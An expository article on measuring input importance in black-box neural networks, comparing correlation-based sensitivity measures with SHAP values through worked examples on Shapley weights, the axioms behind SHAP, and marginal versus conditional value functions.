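# SHAP values and correlation as sensitivity measures for black-box neural networks

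## Sensitivity analysis, black-box models and correlation

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It divides a single prediction among the model's inputs, giving each input a number for how far it pushed that prediction up or down. Analysts often average the sizes of these numbers over many predictions to rank the inputs of a neural network. A much older and simpler way to rank them is to compute the correlation between each input and the output. Both are tools of sensitivity analysis, which Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues define in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* as the study of how a system's outputs relate to its inputs and are influenced by them.

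Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects a model's output. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, distinguish ranking (ordering the inputs by their effect on the output's variability) from screening (finding inputs with so little effect that a modeller can hold them constant). A small medical example illustrates both. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a neural network to predict diabetes from eight clinical measurements and found that glucose, body mass index and age were the leading inputs. They then retrained the network on those three plus insulin. Accuracy on the test patients was about 80%, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs and 69% for a network trained on the four discarded inputs. These figures are rough because there were only 200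 test patients, but the gap between the two four-input networks suggests that the ranking identified inputs that matter for the prediction.

### Why the weights are not enough

A neural network needs a special method of sensitivity analysis because its numbers are hard to interpret, even though its owner can print them all. Each unit in the network multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Miao and Matveev's network had eight inputs, ten hidden units and one output, which makes 90 connection weights. The network is tiny by current standards, but 90 weights are already too many to interpret by eye.

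Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Position Paper*, use the term more loosely, for models whose workings may be open to inspection but are too complex for a person to follow. Most trained neural networks are black boxes in this looser sense.

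Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022), in *NeuralSens*, describe two attempts to condense a network's weights into one score per input. Garson's method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input through the hidden units to the output, sums the products and rescales the total relative to the other inputs. Olden's method sums the signed products without rescaling. Pizarroso and colleagues object that both scores depend only on connection weights, and it is easy to build networks for which such scores are misleading.

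Suppose a network has a single input $x$ and two hidden units that replace negative sums with zero. If $x$ enters one unit with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, and both units feed the output with weight 1, the output is $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. Olden's score is $1\cdot 1+(-1)\cdot 1=0$, although $x$ determines the output completely. If $x$ instead enters both units with weight 1, and the units feed the output with weights 1 and −1, the two paths cancel and the output is always zero, yet Garson's sum before rescaling is 2. The weights stay fixed after training, but their combined effect on the output depends on which units are active, and so on the value of $x$.

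Pizarroso and colleagues prefer to compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which takes the activation functions and input values into account. For the network that computes $|x|$, this derivative is correctly −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Because the effect of $x$ is not a single number, an analyst has to decide where to measure it or how to combine measurements from many places.

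### One prediction or the whole dataset

Local analysis examines a model's behaviour at one point, such as a particular patient, loan applicant or wing design, while global analysis examines it over a whole dataset or range of inputs. Iooss and Lemaître (2014) recount in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* that early local methods varied the inputs slightly around nominal values and computed derivatives there, and that methods covering the inputs' full range of variation followed from the late 1980s.

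Machine-learning researchers use "local" a little differently. For Guidotti and colleagues, local interpretability means understanding the reasons for a single decision, which doesn't require small changes to the inputs. An explanation of one applicant's credit score is local even if it compares the applicant with very different people, because it explains only that score. SHAP is local in this sense. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "attribution" for the same narrow task of splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature, and distinguishes it from the causal question of what would happen if someone intervened on the feature.

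Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, point out that a global analysis generally requires a probability distribution over the inputs, while a local one does not. A global ranking of the inputs therefore depends on both the model and the distribution. An input that has a large effect per unit but varies little in the data can rank below one that has a smaller effect per unit but varies widely, and the order can reverse when someone applies the same network to a different population.

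For large networks, the choice between global and local analysis depends partly on what is feasible. Miao and Matveev ran a global analysis on their diabetes network with up to 65,536 sample points. For an image classifier, whose inputs were the 3,072 colour values of a small picture, they judged a global analysis too difficult and used local measurements instead. Where both are feasible, both can be used. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends global measures for finding the dominant variables and checking that a model behaves plausibly, and local ones for examining particular cases such as failures and anomalies.

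### The prediction or the target

Analysts also choose which output to use, often without noticing. A correlation can use either the network's prediction $f(X)$ or the target $Y$, the real-world quantity that the network learned to predict.

The two are linked through the model's errors. Write the target as $Y=f(X)+e$, where $e$ is whatever the model gets wrong. If the errors are uncorrelated with an input $X_i$, then

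$$\rho(X_i,Y)=\rho(X_i,f(X))\cdot\frac{\sigma_{f}}{\sigma_{Y}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_Y$ are the standard deviations of the prediction and the target. Suppose the predictions have 0.8 times the spread of the target. An input that correlates at 0.5 with the prediction then correlates at 0.4 with the target. The factor is the same for every input, so the ranking does not change. If the errors do correlate with some input, because the network missed part of that input's influence or exaggerated it, the two rankings can come apart.

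Which column is right depends on what the analyst wants to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a bank with a cancer laboratory. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's own model did with the application, not how the world works. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug uses the model only as a means of learning about the biology, and another model would do as well. Relying on one model could mislead the biologist. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) notes that a feature of great value for predicting the target may look unimportant merely because one algorithm makes little use of it. This can happen even with a good model, because many models can fit the same data equally well and yet differ in substance, which Palar and colleagues describe as the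 "Rashomon effect".

The problem is most serious for surrogate models, which are fast models trained to imitate a slow simulation. Researchers use the surrogate's predictions to study the target, which is the simulation's output. Francom and Nachtsheim trained a surrogate on 1,000 runs of a simulation of material strength, and its sensitivity results matched those from two million runs of the simulation itself. Such agreement is not guaranteed. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports a comparison of several surrogates for Schelling's simulation of residential segregation. Their SHAP rankings fell into two groups, and the researchers concluded that in most cases the explanations characterised the surrogate and not the simulation.

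Some methods avoid the choice by measuring a different quantity. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes feature effects, which track changes in the prediction, from feature importance, which tracks how much a feature contributes to prediction accuracy. Measuring importance in this narrower sense always requires the target $Y$, because the prediction error can't be calculated without it.

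### Pearson correlation and its relatives

Pearson correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. For $n$ pairs of an input value $x_j$ and an output value $y_j$, with means $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, the formula is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar{x})(y_j-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

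Each term in the numerator is positive when the input and the output lie on the same side of their means, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. The denominator removes the units and keeps $r$ between −1 and 1. $r$ equals −1 or 1 only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. It therefore measures how well a straight line describes the relation, and its sign gives the direction of the slope.

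Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, where the smallest value becomes 1, the next 2, and so on. It assumes only that the relation is monotone, meaning that the output keeps rising or keeps falling as the input grows. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and the outputs 1, 4, 9, Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the relation is not quite linear, while Spearman correlation is 1 because the inputs and outputs have the same order.

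Both measures take each input separately, ignoring the others. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for feature importance, classes this as marginal association, as opposed to association given the other features. Two further measures adjust for the other inputs. A standardised regression coefficient is an input's coefficient in a linear regression of the output on all inputs, multiplied by the ratio of the input's standard deviation to the output's. It assumes that the effects are linear and additive. If they are, and the inputs are independent, its square is the share of the output's variance that the input accounts for.

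*Age Group Sensitivity Analysis of Epidemic Models* (2025) describes how to compute partial rank correlation. The analyst replaces all values with ranks, then regresses the ranks of the chosen input and the ranks of the output separately on the ranks of the other inputs. The partial rank correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals. The method assumes a monotone relation between the chosen input and the output.

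According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), partial correlation computed without ranks measures how linear an input's relation to the output is, not how important the input is. To see why, suppose $y=100x_1+x_2$, with independent inputs of equal variance. Removing $x_1$ by regression leaves exactly $x_2$, so the partial correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ is 1. The Pearson correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ is about 0.01, which is a far better guide to how much $x_2$ affects the output.

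Rank-based measures such as Spearman correlation suit some non-linear models, but not all. The manual for *SimLab 1.1, Software for Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis, tool for sound modelling*, recommends rank-based measures for models that are non-linear but additive, where the output is a sum of separate functions of each input. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) states that Pearson and Spearman correlation cannot deal with non-monotone behaviour or with interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

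A standard check on these assumptions is the coefficient of determination $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the linear regression reproduces. Iooss and Lemaître demonstrate it on a formula for a river that may overflow a dyke, using 100 runs and five inputs. For the height of the overflow, $R^2$ was 0.98, so the squared coefficients could be read as variance shares, with 0.28 for the river's flow rate and 0.26 for the height of the dyke. For the associated cost, $R^2$ was only 0.70, and using ranks barely improved it. The squared coefficient of the dyke's height was 0.00, although an earlier screening test had classed the height as a strong influence on cost. The height's effect on cost must therefore lie mostly in the 30% of variance that the linear regression does not reproduce.

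The check is more informative for predictions than for targets. An ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so a low $R^2$ against the predictions $f(X)$ must come from curvature or interaction. A low $R^2$ against the targets $Y$ may be due to noise alone.

Despite these limits, correlation is popular, mostly because it requires little computation. All four measures need only a table of inputs and outputs, so the analyst does not have to open the model or run it again. The table can even come from field measurements, with no model at all. Iooss and Lemaître contrast their 100 runs with the 10,000 that a single Sobol' index (a variance share that does not assume linearity) can require. If each run of a simulation takes an hour, 100 runs take about four days and 10,000 take more than a year. The savings matter less for a neural network, which typically returns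 a prediction in a fraction of a second. The case for correlation there rests more on its familiarity and on the many situations in which the analyst has the data but no access to the network.

### A four-input example

A small artificial model makes it possible to check the competing measures by hand. It has four independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the output is

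$$f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4.$$

The term $x_1$ is linear, so each unit of $x_1$ adds one unit to the output, whatever the other inputs are. The term $x_2^2$ is U-shaped, so moving $x_2$ away from zero in either direction raises the output. The last term, $x_3 x_4$, is a pure interaction, so the effect of $x_3$ depends on the value of $x_4$. When $x_4$ is 0, changing $x_3$ has no effect. When $x_4$ is 2, each unit of $x_3$ adds 2 to the output, and when $x_4$ is −2, each unit subtracts 2. The same holds with $x_3$ and $x_4$ exchanged.

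Qian and Mahdi use a closely related function, with a square, a product and a linear term, but draw their inputs uniformly from between 0 and 1, where a square only increases. Centring the inputs on zero covers both the falling and rising sides of the square's U-shaped curve.

The formula stands in for a trained network, and the analyst is assumed not to know it. The analyst can enter any four numbers, read the output, and collect as many rows of inputs and outputs as the analysis needs.

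## How SHAP compares a prediction with and without each feature

Removing a feature shows how much it changes a prediction, but the size of the change depends on which other features are present. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, gives the example of a model that computes a sickness score. The score is 5 for a patient with only fever or only cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. If a patient has both, removing the fever raises the score from 2 to 5, so fever seems to contribute −3. Adding fever to a patient with no symptoms, however, raises the score by 5. Cough gives the same results. The two removals total −6 and the two additions total 10, and neither total matches the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms.

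SHAP combines these conflicting comparisons using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for a problem outside statistics.

### From a team's payoff to a prediction

Shapley's problem is how to divide a payoff that a group of players earns together, when everyone knows what each subset of players could earn without the others. Some players may be useful only in combination, and some may duplicate each other, so it isn't obvious what each one deserves. Shapley's solution gives each player their "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" (Shapley, 1967, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*).

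SHAP applies this to a model by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. Most models cannot accept a partial input, so the analyst has to choose how to fill in the missing features. The value function equals the prediction $f(x)$ when all features are known and the base value when none are. The SHAP values divide the difference between the prediction and the base value among the features.

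For a model with $n$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and the sum runs over every coalition that does not contain $i$, including the empty one. The bracket is the comparison with and without the feature: how much the output changes when $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front of it is the weight of that comparison. Game theorists usually require $v(\varnothing)=0$, whereas a model's base value can be any number, but subtracting the base value from every $v(S)$ leaves all the brackets as they were.

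### Where the weights come from

The factorials count the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over all $n!$ orders.

The weight of a coalition $S$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ features in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by $n!$, the total number of orders, gives the fraction in the formula. For a model with four features, such as $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$, there are 24 orders, and the weights are as follows.

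| Features already present | Coalitions of this size | Orders behind each one | Weight of each one | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The last column is constant because a feature is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last. Each mid-sized coalition gets less weight because more coalitions share the same total. Four of the eight coalitions that $x_3$ can join contain its partner $x_4$: one of size 1, two of size 2 and one of size 3. Their weights add up to 1/12 + 2/12 + 1/4 = 1/2, which matches the share of orders in which $x_4$ arrives before $x_3$.

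Weighting every coalition equally, at 1/8 each, would give the Banzhaf value, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists among the alternatives to the Shapley value. Its drawback is that the shares need not add up to the total payoff. Suppose three players earn 1 if all of them take part and nothing otherwise. Each player makes a difference in only one of the four coalitions he can join, the one containing both of the others. A plain average therefore gives each player 1/4 and leaves 1/4 of the payoff unassigned. The Shapley value gives that coalition a weight of 1/3, so the three shares add up to 1.

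### The sickness score and the three men

With two features there are only two orders, and each has weight 1/2. If fever arrives first, it adds 5, and cough then takes the score from 5 down to 2, a change of −3. If cough arrives first, the two numbers change places. So each symptom receives

$$\phi=\tfrac12\cdot 5+\tfrac12\cdot(-3)=1,$$

and the two values add up to the score of 2. The calculation assumes that leaving out a symptom means setting it to "not present", so that the base value is 0.

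In Lundberg and Lee's other example, three men, A, B and C, answer quiz questions and jointly win a dollar for each correct answer given by the best of them. They get 5, 4 and 0 answers right, so they win 5 dollars. The value of a coalition is the highest score in it. The men can arrive in six different orders, and in each order a man's credit is the amount by which he raises the highest score so far.

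| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A and B split the first four dollars equally because either could have won them alone, and A gets the fifth because only A could have won it. B gets 2 dollars even though removing him from the full team would not have reduced its winnings.

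Both examples can also be solved without listing orders, by splitting the payoff into a piece for each individual and a piece for each interaction. In the sickness score, fever alone is worth 5, cough alone is worth 5, and their interaction is worth −8, because the score with both is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. Shapley's rule divides each piece equally among the features involved in it, so fever receives 5 − 4 = 1. For the three men, the pieces are 5 for A, 4 for B and −4 for the overlap between them, which gives A 5 − 2 = 3 and B 4 − 2 = 2. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's effect alone plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in.

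### Agreement with human intuition

Lundberg and Lee gave the two cases to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Thirty people divided the sickness score between the symptoms, and 52 divided the winnings among the men. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each group with the results of SHAP and two earlier methods, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction) and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference input back through a network). They report that the human answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other two methods.

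The sickness case is weak evidence for averaging over orders, because anyone would probably split 2 points equally between two interchangeable symptoms without a theory of coalitions. The quiz is stronger evidence, since people could reasonably have given everything to A or split the money 5 to 4. But the paper reports only the most common answer in each group, so it's unclear whether nearly everyone gave that answer or only a modest plurality. Participants were also instructed to divide a total among the inputs, which presupposes that an explanation should be a division.

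A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also called SHAP's superiority as a form of explanation "contentious" and judged that the authors had picked cases that favour it. The reviewer gave the example of a unit in an image network that outputs a positive value when a picture matches some pattern well enough and zero otherwise. The unit outputs zero for white noise, and a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive values to the pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest. The reviewer later wrote that the authors had addressed the concerns, though the published study still consists of the same two cases.

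Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that people average over all possible comparisons. Drawing on social science research, they argue that people choose the contrast they find most relevant. In one of their examples, a species of beetle grows long wings if it has either of two mutations and lives at certain temperatures. People tend to explain a particular beetle's long wings by the temperature, which all the long-winged beetles have in common, even when they know which mutation that beetle has. Shapley's rule gives the temperature and the mutation half the credit each, because a beetle with one mutation needs both to grow long wings.

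Agreement with intuition also would not show that the numbers are useful. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's prediction was correct. The user study supports only the narrow claim that many people find Shapley's division natural when they have to divide a total in simple cases like these.

### Three properties and a missing fourth

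Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is mathematical. They consider all methods that explain a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature present, and ask which of these have three properties.

Local accuracy means that the base value and the feature values add up exactly to the prediction:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i .$$

SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value because the steps in any single order do, and so must their average over orders. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input receives a SHAP value of zero. This matters for inputs such as text, where a given word may not occur, but makes no difference for a table with every column filled.

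Consistency requires that if a feature adds at least as much in one model as in another, whichever coalition it joins, its value must be at least as high in the first. A division that Kumar and colleagues discuss breaks this rule. It gives nothing to players who never change the payoff and splits the payoff equally among the others, so A and B would each get 2.50 dollars. If A answered six questions instead of five, B's share would rise to 3 dollars, even though he would still add 4 dollars when he arrives before A and nothing when he arrives after. Consistency requires B's share to stay the same because his contributions have not changed. Under Shapley's rule, B gets 2 dollars in both cases.

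The 2017 paper's central theorem, that only the Shapley formula has all three properties, is false as stated. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, constructs a different rule that has them all. The rule fixes one order of the features and credits each feature with what it adds in that order. Applied to the sickness score with cough always first, it gives cough 5 and fever −3. These values sum to 2, as local accuracy requires. Consistency also holds, because a feature that adds more in every coalition also adds more to the coalition of features before it in the order. The rule lacks symmetry, the property that two features with the same effect in every coalition get the same value.

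Lundberg and Lee had included symmetry in their list of assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016). They dropped it in 2017 because they believed that consistency implied it, and van Batenburg traces the error to a step in their proof that depends on symmetry. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from 2026, repeats the mistake by giving the theorem with three properties.

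The result holds once symmetry is restored. It goes back to the economist H. Peyton Young, who proved in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (1982) that Shapley's is the only symmetric division that uses up the whole payoff and satisfies a monotonicity condition, which is the same as consistency. Van Batenburg adapts this proof to models, applying the conditions only to features that are present in the input. He also corrects the formula printed in the 2017 theorem, which pairs the weights with the wrong coalitions. In one of his examples, the printed formula gives values that add up to 1 instead of 2.

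Young's version replaces an assumption in Shapley's original proof with one that is easier to accept as a requirement on explanations. Shapley assumed additivity, which means that if two games are added together, each player's value in the sum is the sum of his two separate values (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). This makes the proof short because any payoff breaks down into pieces like the ones above, each of which pays out only when a certain group is complete. Symmetry forces an equal split within the group, and additivity allows the splits to be summed. But Kumar and colleagues point out that the sum of two games has no very meaningful interpretation, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the assumption "mathematically convenient". Young's proof instead needs only that a player's value depend on nothing except what that player adds to each coalition.

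The correction does affect one claim that Lundberg and Lee draw from the theorem, that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The fixed-order rule violates neither. Some researchers also give up symmetry on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a cause gets credit for its effects. An analyst who knows the causal order may have good reason to prefer this. The theorem makes SHAP the only choice for someone who wants to treat all features alike.

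### The same formula with another value function

Even the corrected theorem assumes a given value function $v$, which assigns a payoff to every coalition. It identifies a unique way to divide those payoffs but doesn't determine what they should be.

The sickness score shows how much depends on this. Setting an absent symptom to "not present" gave each symptom a value of 1. Suppose instead that an absent symptom counts as unknown, and that half of all patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. With nothing known, the expected score is the average of 0, 5, 5 and 2, which is 3. With only the fever known, it is the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5. With both known, it is 2. The value of fever is now

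$$\phi=\tfrac12(3.5-3)+\tfrac12(2-3.5)=-0.5,$$

and cough gets the same. The model, the patient and the formula have not changed, yet the sign of the answer has. Both answers have all four properties. The values of 1 explain why this patient scores higher than someone without symptoms, and the values of −0.5 explain why the patient scores lower than the average patient. Someone who reports SHAP values without saying which comparison lies behind them has left out information that a reader needs even to interpret the sign.

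### Shapley methods before SHAP

Statisticians and computer scientists had been applying Shapley's formula to models for years before 2017, and their methods differ mainly in the value function.

The statistician William Kruskal in 1987, and Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin in 2001, worked on linear regression with correlated inputs. According to Kumar and colleagues, they let $v(S)$ be the $R^2$ of a regression that uses only the inputs in $S$, so that what they divided was the explained variance over a whole dataset. If one input alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.5, another alone gives 0.4, and both together give 0.6, the shares are

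$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.4)=0.35\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(0.4)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.5)=0.25.$$

Lundberg and Lee count this method among SHAP's forerunners but describe it differently, as comparing single predictions from models trained with and without a feature. Either way, the analyst has to fit a new model for every subset of the inputs, which means more than a million models for 20 inputs.

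Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied the formula to individual predictions of any classifier. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with the idea. Their first version, from 2009, also retrained the classifier for every subset. In their 2010 paper, *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, they left the trained classifier unchanged and averaged its predictions over all possible values of the absent features, treating every value as equally likely.

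Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1, to show why a method should consider all subsets of inputs. Earlier general methods hid one input at a time. Hiding either input changes nothing, because the other still makes the expression true, so those methods assigned no importance to either. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method starts with both inputs hidden, when the expression is true with probability 3/4. Revealing the first input raises this probability by 1/4, and revealing the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 1/8.

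To avoid going through every subset, they drew random samples. Each sample consists of a random order of the features and a random comparison case. For every feature that comes before $i$ in the order, the program replaces the comparison case's value with the explained case's value. It then obtains one prediction with $i$ replaced as well and one without. The average difference between the two predictions estimates the contribution of $i$. They calculated that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. They tried the method on several kinds of classifier, including a neural network that they had allowed to overfit random data and whose accuracy was no better than chance. The method explained what that network had learned, even though the data contained no real pattern. In a 2014 paper, they drew the values of absent features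 from the training data, which is closer to what SHAP software does now.

In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick proposed nearly the same calculation in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, out of concern about opaque decisions in credit, insurance and policing. Their value function simulates an intervention by replacing the absent features with randomly drawn values, which breaks any correlation between them and the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee describe the paper's sampling procedure as almost identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, though developed independently.

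The averaging used in SHAP therefore predates 2017, when Lundberg and Lee named the method. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all explain a prediction as a sum over features, and argued that such methods should use Shapley values. They also contributed faster algorithms, Kernel SHAP for any model and Deep SHAP for neural networks. Their value function is the expected prediction given the features in $S$, but to make it easier to compute, they allowed the absent features to be drawn as if they were independent of the present ones.

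## What it means to leave a feature out

A neural network multiplies every input by a weight, so an analyst who wants the output "without" a patient's glucose level has to replace it with another number or use a different model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this choice of value function as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

### Four value functions

$x_S$ denotes the values of the features in a coalition $S$ for the case being explained, and $\bar S$ denotes the features outside $S$. Capital letters denote values that vary over the data.

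| Rule | Value function | What stands in for the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $v(S)=f_S(x_S)$ | Nothing: a second model $f_S$ uses only the features in $S$ |
| Fixed baseline | $v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})$ | Values from one reference input $x'$ |
| Marginal | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | Values from background data, regardless of $x_S$ |
| Conditional | $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | Values from cases that share $x_S$ |

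Retraining avoids made-up values, but it compares different models. A network trained without glucose will probably rely more on body mass index. The resulting importance values measure what each feature can add when the model can adapt to its absence, and may provide little information about how the original network used that feature.

The fixed-baseline rule needs only one query per coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) recommend it in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, under the name Baseline Shapley. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average input or, for images, a blurred copy. The drawback is that a feature whose value equals the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. In the four-input model $f(x)=x_1+x_2^2+x_3x_4$, a baseline of zeros gives $x_2$ an attribution of $x_2^2$, while averaging over the data gives $x_2^2-1$, because the average of $x_2^2$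 is 1. When $x_2=0$, these attributions are 0 and −1, and only the second reflects that an $x_2$ of zero makes the prediction lower than usual.

Under the marginal rule, the program takes each row of background data, overwrites the columns in $S$ with the explained case's values and runs the network, then averages the outputs over all rows. Each background row therefore serves as a baseline. The absent features' values all come from the same row, so these features keep their correlations with each other but lose their correlations with the present features.

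The conditional rule uses only the rows that match the explained case on $S$, and leaves them unchanged. Suppose $S$ contains only age, and the patient is 70. The marginal rule sets the age in every row to 70, so some rows combine an age of 70 with a 20-year-old's blood pressure. The conditional rule averages the model's predictions over actual 70-year-olds. This average has the smallest expected squared error of any guess at the prediction based only on the features in $S$. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives this as one reason for using the conditional rule.

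Exact matches are rare when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if none of the case's values occurs elsewhere in the data, all features get equal shares, whatever the model does. Whichever feature comes first narrows the data to the case itself and receives the whole difference from the base value, and averaging over orders then divides that difference equally. Analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, propose methods such as fitting a normal distribution to the features or giving more weight to rows close to the explained case. Another option is to train a regression that predicts the network's output from the features in $S$, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe in *shapr*.

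Regressing the network's output $f(X)$ on the kept features $x_S$ resembles retraining the network on those features alone. The two give the same result if the original network returns the average target for each input and the retrained network $f_S$ does the same with fewer features, since then $f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_S]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid x_S]$. Real networks only approximate these averages, so in practice the results differ.

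Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional rule, then simplify it to the marginal rule by assuming that the features are independent. If they also assume that the model is linear, they can replace the absent features with their means, which is a fixed baseline. Jullum and colleagues report that almost all SHAP packages compute only marginal values. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, also default to the marginal rule, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Yet Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, still define SHAP by conditional expectations, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard. A paper that gives the conditional formula may therefore have used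 software that computes marginal values. The two rules give the same values when the inputs are independent, which is seldom the case in real data.

### An input that the model ignores

The smallest example in which the two rules differ has two standard normal inputs with correlation $\rho$. The model is $f(x)=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. The base value is 0, and the rules assign different values to only one coalition.

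| Coalition | Marginal $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | $\rho x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

If someone knows only $x_2$, the marginal rule still draws $x_1$ from all the data, where its average is 0. The conditional rule draws it from cases with this particular $x_2$, where its average is $\rho x_2$. Averaging over the two orders gives marginal SHAP values of $(x_1,\,0)$. The conditional values are

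$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(x_1-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-\rho x_2)=x_1-\tfrac{\rho x_2}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(\rho x_2-0)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_1)=\tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}.$$

When $\rho=0.8$, $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, the prediction is 0, the same as the base value, and marginal SHAP gives both inputs zero. Conditional SHAP gives −0.8 to $x_1$ and +0.8 to $x_2$. Knowing only that $x_2$ is 2 raises the expected prediction to 1.6, and then learning that $x_1$ is 0 returns it to 0.

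The Pearson correlation between $x_2$ and the prediction is $\rho$, so correlation also credits an input that the model ignores. In conditional SHAP, adding $x_2$ first changes the expected output by $\rho x_2$, which is the prediction of a linear regression of the output on $x_2$ alone. Adding $x_2$ second changes nothing. Conditional SHAP averages the two changes, so in this example its value is halfway between the association that correlation measures and the marginal SHAP value of zero.

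The effect also appears in real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality among 25,535 participants in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, the conditional rule gave it credit although the model did not use it, and the other features' shares shrank. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs, and the conditional rule gave non-zero values to the other seven.

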